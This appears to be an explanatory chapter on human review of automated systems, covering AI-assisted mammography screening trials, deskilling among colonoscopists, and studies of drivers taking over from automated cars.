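Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers at four sites in south-west Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, a commercial program called Transpara first scored each mammogram's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

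Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, report that radiologists could see the software's score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but the marks stayed hidden until the radiologist turned them on. Radiologists were instructed to do this at the end of the reading. The software could not clear or recall anyone. The radiologist could clear the woman, recall her or send the case to a consensus meeting of two radiologists, but was instructed to recall anyone in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

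The researchers showed the score early because they expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms among low-scoring women if they knew cancer was rare in that group, and to miss fewer cancers among high-scoring women if they knew it was common there. This approach uses the prevalence effect and deliberately introduces a form of the influence that worried the experimenters in the previous section.

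Sixteen radiologists read the mammograms. They rolled a die before each session to decide which group to read, so the same people worked both with and without the software. The women did not know which group they were in, but the radiologists did.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Human readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
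| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the Swedish MASAI trial did 44% fewer readings and found 76 more cancers, with only seven more false alarms. The number of consensus meetings hardly changed, whereas replacing the second reader with software in London had raised the number of arbitrations by 53%. One likely reason is that the London software's result counted as a separate reading, which could differ from the human reader's, while radiologists in MASAI used the software's output only as advice.

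### Interval cancers and the 20% margin

Finding more cancers may not benefit women, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm (overdiagnosis) and others might have been just as treatable at the next screening. Interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds, are often more aggressive or advanced than those found at screening. If a new method finds dangerous cancers earlier, there should be fewer interval cancers, so the researchers made the interval cancer rate MASAI's main outcome.

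MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is no worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. To show this, the researchers had to rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% above the control group's, an increase of about one interval cancer for every 2,800 women. A service might reasonably accept that small risk in return for nearly halving the number of readings.

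Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report that the interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial passed because the upper end of that interval was below its limit of 1.20. The true effect could still be a fall of up to 35%, no change or a rise of up to 18%.

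The trial therefore does not establish the 12% reduction in interval cancers reported in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), which rests on a difference of 11 women. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were large (38 against 48) or of an aggressive subtype (43 against 59). These differences are encouraging, but the researchers report them only descriptively.

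The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant but is less informative than it looks. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus interval cancers, which was 338 of 420 with AI and 262 of 355 without. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of women with cancer, yet the AI group's total was 65 higher. Most of the additional cancers found with the software's help therefore had no counterpart among the control group's interval cancers. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the control group did, its sensitivity would still have risen to 78%.

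Most of those 65 cancers may have counterparts in the control group that will be found at the next screening, in which case finding them early could benefit the women. Some may be overdiagnosed. Hernström and colleagues were somewhat reassured by the types of cancer. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. None of the additional in situ cancers of the milk ducts was of the lowest grade, the kind most likely to be harmless. The next round of screening should help to show how many cancers were overdiagnosed. Deaths would be a better measure, but they take many years to count.

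### What the Swedish radiologists added

MASAI had no group in which the software decided alone, so it can't show how many of the software's errors the radiologists corrected. It does show that they often overruled the software. The software gave 3,800 women the top score of 10, but the radiologists recalled only 1,110 women in the whole group, including some for symptoms they had reported. The radiologists recalled 38.9% of the 655 women in the top 1% of risk, despite the instruction to recall nearly all of them.

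Hernström and colleagues take this as evidence that radiologists need to make the final decision. They are surely right that recalling everyone with a score of 10 would have produced thousands of false alarms, but a higher threshold would also have removed many of them without any human review. To judge how good the radiologists' rejections were, we would need to know how many of the roughly 400 women they dismissed from the top 1% turned out to have cancer. In London, the arbitrators dismissed 93 cancers that the software had flagged.

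The benefit may have grown with practice. AI-supported reading found 20% more cancers than standard reading among the first 80,000 women, and 29% more by the end of the trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists came to trust the software as they learned what happened to the women they had recalled. This fits the argument that people use a machine better when they get feedback. However, the later part of the trial included so few cancers that chance could also explain the rise.

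The trial used one AI system and one make of mammography machine, and nearly all the radiologists had more than five years' experience. Sweden also recalls few women for further tests by international standards. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), Ignacio Miranda, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, warns that results could differ with other software or less experienced radiologists.

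### AITIC: leaving low-risk exams unread

The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, came closer to removing the reviewer. Under its AI strategy, software labelled low-risk exams as normal and no radiologist looked at them. Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, the trial included 31,301 women aged 50 to 71 who attended routine screening between March 2022 and January 2024.

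The researchers used a paired design, applying both strategies to every woman. Under the standard strategy, two radiologists read her exam without AI. Under the AI strategy, Transpara scored the exam first. Exams with scores of 1 to 7 counted as normal without further reading, and two radiologists read the rest with the software's help. Because both strategies covered the same women, differences between groups could not distort the result.

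The software labelled 19,917 exams (63.6%) as normal, and the number of human readings fell from 62,602 to 22,768. The AI strategy still found more cancers than standard reading, 228 compared with 198, or 7.3 compared with 6.3 per 1,000 women. It also recalled more women (5.5% compared with 4.8%), with about six additional needless recalls for each additional cancer found.

AITIC was also a non-inferiority trial, with a relative margin of 5%. The AI strategy was significantly better than standard reading at detecting cancer, but it failed the non-inferiority test on recalls because the recall rate rose by 14.8%. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the recall rate achieved non-inferiority, but a rise of that size can't meet a 5% margin.

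### The cancers nobody would have read

Together, the two strategies found 252 cancers. Both found 174 of these, the AI strategy alone found 54 and standard reading alone found 24. Of those 24, 11 were in exams that the software had labelled normal, so these women would have received a normal result without standard reading. The other 13 were in exams that two radiologists had read with the software's help. The AI strategy therefore missed slightly more of the known cancers in exams that radiologists read than in exams that they did not, although the 54 cancers that only it found were also all in exams that radiologists read.

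The 19,917 low-risk exams included eleven cancers, or about one in 1,800. The standard readers needed nearly 40,000 readings to find them, about 3,600 for each cancer. Under the AI strategy, radiologists found one cancer per 100 readings. This is the strongest argument for leaving the low-risk exams unread, since radiologists could probably find more cancers elsewhere in the same hours, provided the service uses that time for screening.

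The trial, however, both left low-risk exams unread and gave radiologists software for the riskier third. The whole gain in detection came from the software, because leaving exams unread can't find cancers. A service that adopted the software but kept human readers for every exam might have found up to 239 cancers instead of 228. Radiologists might have found fewer of the extra 11 if they knew that the software had called those exams normal.

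The results also differed between ordinary two-dimensional mammography and tomosynthesis, in which a computer combines X-rays taken from several angles into a picture of the breast in thin layers.

| | 2D mammography | Tomosynthesis |
|---|---:|---:|
| Women | 17,333 | 13,968 |
| Reduction in human readings | 62.1% | 65.5% |
| Change in cancers found per 1,000 women | +1.6 | Little change |
| Change in recall rate, percentage points | +1.3 | Little change |
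| Known cancers in exams labelled normal | 2 | 9 |

In tomosynthesis, about one unread exam in 1,000 contained a cancer that the standard readers found, compared with about one in 5,400 in two-dimensional mammography. This comparison may make the software look safer on two-dimensional images than it is, because the trial could count a cancer as missed only if the standard readers found it. Tomosynthesis can reveal cancers that overlapping tissue hides in a flat image, so the two-dimensional exams may have contained more cancers that neither the software nor the radiologists found.

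For the same reason, 11 is a minimum. Interval cancers among the women whose exams the software labelled normal would show how many more there were. But the paired design can't compare the two strategies on interval cancers, because doctors investigated a woman if either strategy recalled her. No group of women relied on the AI strategy alone, and every woman with a low score still had two radiologists look at her images. Measuring what happens without the radiologists would require a trial that randomly assigns some women to have no human reader when their score is low.

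### PRAIM: radiologists choose when to use the software

The German PRAIM study is much larger than either trial, but it was not randomised. It covered 463,094 women at 12 screening sites. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) analysed 461,818 of them in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the software.

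Two radiologists read every mammogram in both groups. Those who used the software saw a "normal" tag on exams it classified as clearly harmless. They saw nothing at first on exams it rated highly suspicious, but if a radiologist cleared one, a warning showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. With this warning, which the company calls the safety net, the software reviews the human decision.

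The warning appeared for 2,233 women. Radiologists changed their decision for 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. More than a third of these recalls found a cancer, compared with about one in seven of all recalls in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the other radiologist might have caught some of them. The radiologists rejected the remaining 1,156 warnings, and only follow-up can show how often that was a mistake.

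The estimated cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, a rise of 17.6% (interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was about the same. These estimates depend heavily on a statistical correction, because radiologists chose exam by exam whether to use the software. Some used it to read the exams tagged "normal" and then switched to their usual viewer for the harder ones, which left more cancers in the group without AI. In the uncorrected data, detection was about 8% higher with AI, and recalls were 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4. The correction held up when the researchers tested it in several ways, but a randomised trial would not have needed it.

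PRAIM also offers some evidence about unread exams. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 exams tagged "normal". In the other group, where radiologists did not use the software's viewer for their report, they found 25 among 107,164 exams that the software rated the same way, nearly twice the rate. A "normal" tag may have made readers less careful, as the missing prompts seem to have done in Taib's eye-tracking experiment. The median reading of a tagged exam took 16 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for an exam with neither a tag nor a warning. But radiologists in the AI group recalled slightly more of the women with tagged exams, which isn't what one would expect if they were being careless. The difference in detection is also based on only 45 cancers and could be due to chance.

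Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged exams. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have been 15% lower. The calculation used existing records, so it could include only the cancers that the radiologists found.

### ScreenTrustCAD: replacing one reader

In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and a program from Lunit independently read the mammograms of 55,581 women. If any of the three flagged a woman, radiologists discussed her case and decided whether to recall her. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2023), the readers flagged 6,002 women and the discussions led to 1,716 recalls. The researchers could then work out which cancers each combination of the three readers would have sent to discussion.

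*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) reports that software plus one radiologist led to 1.04 times as many cancer diagnoses as two radiologists, and software alone led to 0.98 times as many. Even when software did the first reading alone, radiologists decided on every recall. Without them, each of the software's false alarms would have brought a healthy woman back for tests.

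Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues found in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* that, among the recalled women, cancer was more common if the software had flagged the mammogram than if a radiologist had. The software's flags may have been better. Or the radiologists may have demanded stronger evidence before acting on a flag from the software, which would raise the share of cancers among the women they recalled but also lead them to dismiss some women with cancer, as happened in London.

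### What each study compares

| Study | Arrangement with software | Compared with | How researchers compared them |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | One radiologist for scores 1–9, two for 10, all with software | Two radiologists without software | Random assignment |
| AITIC | No radiologist for scores 1–7, two with software for 8–10 | Two radiologists without software | Both strategies for every woman |
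| PRAIM | Two radiologists, at least one with software | Two radiologists without software | Radiologists chose, with statistical correction |
| ScreenTrustCAD | Software with or without one radiologist, then human discussion | Two radiologists, then human discussion | All readings for every woman |

None of these studies tests a machine that makes every decision alone. Under AITIC's AI strategy, and in the ScreenTrustCAD arrangement where software was the only first reader, the software could clear a woman without human review, but only people could recall her. In MASAI and PRAIM, people made every decision to clear or recall.

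The studies differ in design, so their average is hard to interpret. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies with 1.03 million exams and found that reading with AI detected 1.01 times as many cancers as double reading (interval 0.96 to 1.07). When the software sorted exams by risk, the ratio was 1.02 (0.98 to 1.07). Recalls did not change either. On this evidence, a screening service could reduce the number of readings without detecting fewer cancers, but should not expect to detect more.

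MASAI's 29% gain looks very different, perhaps partly because the French analysis included retrospective studies, whose old records tend to leave out cancers that only the software would have caught. Ciurescu and colleagues raise a problem that could instead inflate the gain. In their review, the non-randomised studies of live programmes had a larger and more precise pooled gain (1.22, interval 1.08 to 1.37) than the randomised and paired trials (1.13, interval 0.83 to 1.55), as one would expect if radiologists or clinics that use AI differ from those that don't. They therefore give most weight to MASAI, and conclude that the evidence supports using AI as a second reader or to sort exams, but not to replace radiologists. Their search ended in 2025, before AITIC and before MASAI's interval cancer results.

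Software can also add a reading instead of replacing one. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a British study, GEMINI, in which two people read each mammogram as usual. If they decided against recall but the software disagreed, two or three senior readers looked again. These extra readings found 11 additional cancers among 10,889 women, or about one per 1,000. The gain was similar to that in AITIC, but the number of ordinary readings did not fall.

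### Whether a programme may leave exams unread

A screening programme's rules are separate from a product's approval and can be stricter. The English programme requires two human readers, according to Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. Replacing even one of them with software would require changing the national guidelines. Germany's binding guideline also requires two radiologists. Neither programme could adopt AITIC's strategy under these rules.

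Professional advice is similarly cautious. The European Society of Breast Imaging's recommendations, published in *ESR Essentials* (Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues, 2025), treat AI as an optional aid whose findings a radiologist may overrule without explaining why in the report. The society accepts that software could partly replace one of two readers if the programme monitors the results closely. The AITIC researchers call for more work on the legal and safety questions that unread exams raise. Jessie Gommers, the first author of MASAI's final report, said in a statement reproduced by ecancer that the trial "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI".

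Kelly and colleagues ran Google's software silently at 12 London sites, using a threshold set from mammograms taken around 2016. It flagged 11% to 12% of women, two to three times as many as the first human readers did, and the researchers had to reset the threshold after about two weeks. Too many flags are easy to notice, but if the software began to label too many exams as normal and nobody read them, the first sign might be a rise in interval cancers a year or two later. A service could guard against this by having radiologists read a random sample of the low-risk exams, but the sample would have to be large because cancers are so rare among them.

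*Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* modelled 100,000 British women invited to screening from the age of 50 and found, by contrast, that replacing both human readers with AI was very likely to be the most cost-effective option. Two human readers plus AI produced the largest health gain but cost too much for what it added. These results come from a model, and the paper's authors warn that the software's small advantage in accuracy might shrink in routine use.

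Regulators have gone further in allowing autonomous reading of chest X-rays. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which can report a normal chest X-ray with no radiologist involved. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) tested it on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. ChestLink flagged 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays but cleared only 28% of the normal ones, or 7.8% of the total. That saves far less work than AITIC's strategy, mainly because most of these patients had something abnormal on their X-ray. The study was retrospective, so it didn't test what happens to patients when no radiologist reads the image.

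### Unaided skill after months with AI

If radiologists keep the final decision but lose some of their ability to find cancer, their review becomes less valuable. Bainbridge made this argument about plant operators in 1983, with only indirect evidence that skills fade. The most discussed recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

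In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began using software at the end of 2021 to spot growths in the colon. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used the software. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with examinations done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

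Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. After it arrived, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it. The difference of six percentage points (interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after the researchers allowed for patients' age and sex. They attribute the drop to doctors getting used to the software's help and becoming less attentive when it is switched off.

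That may be right, but the study was observational and much else could have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, who researches clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. He also doubted that such experienced doctors would lose skill within three months.

The examinations with AI partly support the critics. In the later period, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also lower than the 28.4% they had found without it a few months earlier. If the software helps at all, something else seems to have reduced detection, such as workload or a different mix of patients. Lost skill could also have lowered this figure, since the doctor still has to steer the camera and inspect the bowel.

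MASAI allows a rough check on whether radiologists lose skill when they use AI, because the same radiologists read with and without it for about 20 months. Standard reading found 5.1 cancers per 1,000 among the first 80,000 women in the trial and 5.0 per 1,000 overall, which implies roughly 4.6 per 1,000 in the last quarter. A fall of that size, based on about 60 cancers, could easily be chance. If it did reflect fading skill, part of the software's apparent advantage would have come from worsening reading in the control group.

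## Experiments and observation of drivers who supervise a car

A driver correcting a car often can't take a few extra seconds, as a radiologist usually can with a difficult mammogram, because at 70 miles per hour the car covers about 31 metres every second. Many experiments therefore measure how quickly people take over. A fast takeover can still be a bad one, because drivers can touch the controls before they understand the scene. Some drivers never intervene, even though they are watching the road.

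### The stages of a takeover

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway while the driver plays a game on a phone. The car approaches roadworks it can't handle and sounds a takeover request. The driver has to notice the request, look at the road, work out what is happening, decide whether to brake or steer, and then do it well. Meanwhile, they have to put down the phone and get their hands and feet back to the controls. These stages can overlap. For example, a driver may grab the wheel by reflex before knowing the reason for the request.

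*Automated driving, Requirements for drivers*, from the German insurers' accident research department (UDV), timed these stages for 60 people aged 20 to 76 in a driving simulator. The table shows when 90% of heavily distracted drivers had completed each stage, and how far a car would have travelled by then.

| Stage | Time after the request | Distance at 70 mph |
|---|---:|---:|
| First look at the road | 3–4 s | 94–125 m |
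| Hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 s | 188–219 m |
| Automation switched off | 7–8 s | 219–250 m |
| First glances at the mirror and speedometer | 12–15 s | 376–469 m |

The researchers used the last row as a sign that the driver had become aware of the situation. The sign is rough, because a driver can understand an obstacle ahead without checking a mirror, or glance at a mirror without taking anything in. People who had been driving manually also took several seconds to make these glances. Automation delayed the glances by up to five seconds, so it accounts for only part of the 12 to 15 seconds.

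### Average takeover times

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), the largest pooled analysis, covers 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It defines takeover time as the time from a takeover request, or from the appearance of a hazard if there was no request, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 70 miles per hour travels 85 metres.

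The averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, largely because the tasks differed so much. In one experiment, people had to brake when they saw a red stop sign, and took 0.87 seconds. In another they had a 60-second countdown, and took almost 20. Comparisons within the same experiment are more informative:

| Difference between conditions | Change in average takeover time |
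|---|---:|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Doing a visual task with hands free | +0.29 s |
| Receiving a request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Taking over for the second time, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Hearing the request, compared with only seeing it | −1.41 s |

The last comparison comes from five or fewer studies. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels about 42 metres further before the driver takes over if the driver is using a handheld device. Zhang and colleagues recommend banning such devices wherever a driver may need to take over urgently. They found no consistent effect of age, even though some experiments compared drivers in their twenties with drivers of about 70. Older drivers may compensate by being more cautious.

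Drivers who have more time to take control from the car use more of it, to check mirrors or adjust their seat. A short takeover time may therefore show only that the situation was urgent. Several experiments found that people under time pressure responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard, so carmakers should probably not aim for the shortest possible takeover time.

Averages also don't show the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash. A driver who never responds has no response time to include, so the average is too low. Zhang and colleagues say that their analysis can't be used to estimate crash risk or to set a safe amount of warning.

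### Urgent and unhurried takeovers

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied non-emergency takeovers, such as a planned exit from a motorway. In a simulator at 70 miles per hour, their 26 participants either read a newspaper or monitored the car. According to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, in which time the car would travel 59 to 804 metres. Reading made people slower and their times more variable.

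Drivers took an average of 2.96 seconds to resume control in the earlier experiments that Eriksson and Stanton reviewed, most of which involved an approaching hazard. A designer who allowed seven seconds based on those experiments would rush many drivers in ordinary handovers. Eriksson warns that rushed drivers might swerve or brake harshly when nothing is in the way, which could endanger nearby traffic.

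Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017), in *Transition to Manual*, then compared the simulator with real motorways, where 12 people drove a Tesla with Autopilot on. The median takeover time was 3.08 seconds on the road and 4.56 in the simulator. Real traffic may have made people quicker, but the controls and training also differed. Drivers in the simulator had to press a button on a central screen, while those in the Tesla could brake or steer. The Tesla drivers had also had extra training, which the insurers required.

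The same paper reports strong correlations between times on the road and in the simulator, and presents them as evidence that simulators are valid for this research. But the researchers sorted both sets of times from shortest to longest before correlating them, and any two lists sorted this way will rise together. The correlation suggests that the two distributions have a similar shape, but it doesn't show that a person who is slow in a simulator will be slow on the road.

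Test drivers are faster still. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from four manufacturers' reports of 1,143 takeovers. Companies pay test drivers to watch for trouble, so their times are weak evidence of how quickly an owner watching a film would respond.

### How much warning to give

The time budget is the time between the request and the point at which the car can no longer cope. Experimenters commonly use seven seconds. Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and found that the recommended budgets in a set of examples ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. In the examples that also reported takeover times, drivers needed 2.65 seconds on average to take over, and the recommended budget left another 6.00 seconds to deal with the problem.

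Liang and colleagues propose that the car should predict how long its driver will need to take over, then add a buffer. A driver with a phone in heavy traffic would get an earlier request than one already looking at an empty road. *When Context Dominates* (2026) cites evidence that alerts which adapt to the driver's mental state improve takeovers.

The car must detect a problem early enough to give the driver time to respond, which can be difficult. At 70 miles per hour, it must detect an obstacle 219 metres away to give seven seconds' warning, and 469 metres away to give 15 seconds. It can do that for roadworks on a map but perhaps not for a mattress that has just fallen off a lorry. A driver who gets an early request and sees nothing wrong may also take it for a false alarm and ignore it.

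### Hands on the wheel, mind elsewhere

*Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025), a study from Britain's Department for Transport, shows that takeover time can reveal little about a driver's awareness. The study put 97 people in simulators at two universities. Each had eight short drives, during which they read a magazine, did a puzzle, used a phone, drank water, pretended to eat popcorn or did nothing. After two to four minutes the car requested a takeover, because of roadworks or because a traffic jam had cleared.

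Participants often continued phone tasks while they started to drive. This shortened their takeover times because they did not stop to put the phone away, so takeover time alone would make them look like better drivers than someone who first put the lid back on a pen. Eye tracking showed that participants rarely checked their mirrors after the takeover request and looked mainly at the road and the speedometer.

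Participants took less than half a second longer to take over for roadworks than for the clearing traffic jam, though the car covers about 15 metres in that time. Some took longer than ten seconds, the figure used in international rules for automated lane keeping. But the researchers had not told them about any limit and had asked them to take over as soon as they felt "ready and safe to do so", so some may have been slow because they were being careful.

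No single measure seems to capture how well a driver takes back control from the car. In a simulator experiment, *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) used drivers' awareness of the situation and their spare mental capacity to predict how fast they responded, how safely they drove and how they experienced the takeover. The two factors had distinct, complementary roles. Drivers may take longer to regain stable driving than to touch the controls or understand the scene. A conference paper by Schwarz cites data suggesting that after a highly automated drive, people may need about 15 seconds to take back control and as many as 40 before they are driving steadily. A car at 70 miles per hour travels about 1.25 kilometres in 40 seconds.

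### What Level 3 asks of the driver

Takeover times matter most for Level 3 (conditional automation), because the driver may stop watching the road until the system requests a takeover. The driver must still stay awake and able to drive, so sleeping in the back seat is not allowed. Whether the driver may read or watch a film depends on the country.

Under the United Nations rules for automated lane keeping, the car keeps driving after it requests a takeover. If the driver doesn't respond, the car may begin a "minimum risk manoeuvre", such as slowing to a stop, but normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. Going by the German insurers' figures, ten seconds is enough for most distracted drivers to get their hands and feet to the controls and switch off the automation, but not to check the mirror and speedometer.

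The fallback matters because some people won't respond at all. *Great need for research into human takeover from automated driving*, by the German vehicle inspection company DEKRA, describes a test in which people took 5.1 seconds on average to put their hands on the wheel, but four never tried to take control. A car that stops itself can avoid a crash in many situations when the driver doesn't respond, though stopping in a motorway lane is also dangerous.

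The first Level 3 systems to reach customers worked mainly in slow motorway traffic. In Japan, Honda began leasing 100 cars equipped with such a system in 2021. Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022 and BMW followed with Personal Pilot in 2024, both initially limited to 60 kilometres per hour. At that speed the car travels 167 metres in ten seconds, compared with 313 metres at 70 miles per hour. Low speed makes the ten-second rule much easier to defend, and that safety margin shrinks as manufacturers raise the limit.

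### What simulators leave out

Only five of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled used a real car. A simulator lets researchers repeat the same hazard for every participant without hurting anyone. But a participant who faces no danger has less reason to hurry, which may make takeovers slower in a simulator than in a real car.

Other features of the experiments make people react faster than they would on the road. Most sessions are short, so drivers have little time to become bored or sleepy. In the British study, each stretch of automated driving lasted at most four minutes. Participants also know that something will happen, and 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under several conditions. People take over about a second faster the second time, so averages over repeated trials probably understate how long a first, unexpected takeover would take.

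These errors don't cancel out, so an average from a simulator is a poor basis for setting a time budget. The direction of an effect, such as the delay from a handheld phone, is more trustworthy, but its size may differ outside the simulator. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues tested 17 drivers on a track for *Automation Aftereffects* and found smaller after-effects of automation on their driving than simulator studies had reported.

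Participants received a takeover request in about 93% of the conditions that Zhang and colleagues analysed. A driver supervising partial automation usually gets no request, because a car can't warn about an obstacle it hasn't detected.

### Watching the road and hitting the obstacle

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested what drivers do without a request to take over. Their 106 participants were Volvo employees who did not work on automated driving. On a Swedish test track, each sat in a Volvo that followed another car for 30 minutes at up to 70 kilometres per hour. The researchers had fitted the Volvo with software that steered and kept its speed and distance almost perfectly.

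Then the car in front swerved and revealed a stationary balloon car or a full rubbish bag, about three seconds ahead. For the first 30 drivers, the Volvo braked by itself. The other 76 had to avoid the obstacle themselves, and 21 of them (28%) hit it.

| Instructions | Reminders | Drivers | Hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Two-page manual | Look at the road | 16 | 5 |
| Classroom training | Look at the road | 30 | 7 |
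| Classroom training | Look at the road and hold the wheel | 30 | 9 |

In the classroom training, drivers were told explicitly that the car did not detect objects on the road, and they watched a video about steering or braking to avoid one. Reminders to hold the wheel got people to hold it but did not reduce crashes. Seven of the nine people who crashed in the group given reminders had their hands on the wheel beforehand. With only 30 drivers in each group, a moderate benefit or harm could easily have gone undetected.

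According to Victor and colleagues, the drivers crashed because half an hour of faultless driving had led them to expect the car to deal with the obstacle. One driver said, "I thought that the car would brake or stop". On a scale from 1 to 7, drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who didn't. They gave these ratings after the event, so some may have been justifying what they had done. But 11 of the 16 who crashed after classroom training also said they had realised too late that they needed to act.

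These drivers were looking at the obstacle and waiting for the car to react. This differs from distraction, in which the driver doesn't see the obstacle and a reminder to look up can help. At 70 kilometres per hour, they had about 58 metres. Hard braking (8 metres per second squared) takes about 24 metres, which leaves less than two seconds to find out whether the car will brake before it is too late to stop. Waiting is reasonable if the car usually acts, but by the time the driver knows that it won't, it may be too late to intervene. Waiting in this way is a form of overreliance in which the driver accepts the car's decision to carry on.

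Distraction can't be fully ruled out as a cause of the crashes. Among the drivers with classroom training, 38% of those who crashed had glanced away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who avoided the obstacle. Glancing away may have contributed to some of the crashes, or drivers who trusted the car may have felt free to look elsewhere.

The 28% also can't be used to estimate what would happen on public roads, because two test leaders sat in the car, there was no other traffic, and the obstacles were soft. Two of the five drivers who hit the bag in the 16-driver group said they had chosen not to intervene. No group drove the same route manually, so the experiment can't show how many crashes automation added. It does show that a driver can have eyes on the road, hands on the wheel and correct instructions, and still fail as a reviewer.

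A visible mistake earlier in the drive didn't prevent this. Halfway through, the car had drifted into the next lane with each of those 16 drivers, and six of them did nothing. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the bag. Either they had learned little from the drift, or they had regained their trust by then.

### After weeks of use

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has followed drivers for much longer than thirty minutes. In a trial it reported in 2020, ten people drove a Volvo with partial automation for four weeks, and another ten drove a Range Rover that controlled only its speed. By the end, the Volvo drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. They were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel with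 the automation on as when driving manually.

Filming drivers in ordinary traffic avoids most of the problems of a simulator, but the trial had only ten drivers, and someone who takes both hands off the wheel may still be watching the road. The drivers' habits changed in a worrying direction, though the trial was far too small to show whether they crashed more.

Owners' accounts suggest a similar problem. In 2022 the IIHS published a survey of about 600 regular users of partial automation. In it, 53% of General Motors Super Cruise users said they were comfortable treating the car as self-driving, as did 42% of Tesla Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users, although all three systems require the driver to supervise.

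The gap between the brands could come from the designs, the advertising or the kind of person who buys each car. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain roads while a camera checks where they are looking, so some may have been reporting comfort with using the feature as intended. But these were regular users, and some still did not understand that they had to supervise the car. Months without an accident may even convince drivers that they don't need to, as half an hour seems to have done on the Swedish track.

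### Driver monitoring

A driver monitoring system tries to detect when the driver has stopped supervising. Older systems check for a hand on the steering wheel by measuring small turning forces or using touch sensors. Newer systems track the driver's head and eyes with a camera, often with infrared light so that it works at night. If the driver looks away or lets go for too long, the car shows a message, then sounds an alarm, and may finally slow down or switch off the automation.

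Steering sensors can miss a hand that rests lightly on the wheel, and cameras can work poorly in dim light or when the driver's face is covered. In interviews for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Tesla drivers described warnings to hold the wheel when they were already holding it. A driver who gets many false warnings may learn to silence them with a quick tug, which shows that a hand is on the wheel but not whether the driver is watching the road.

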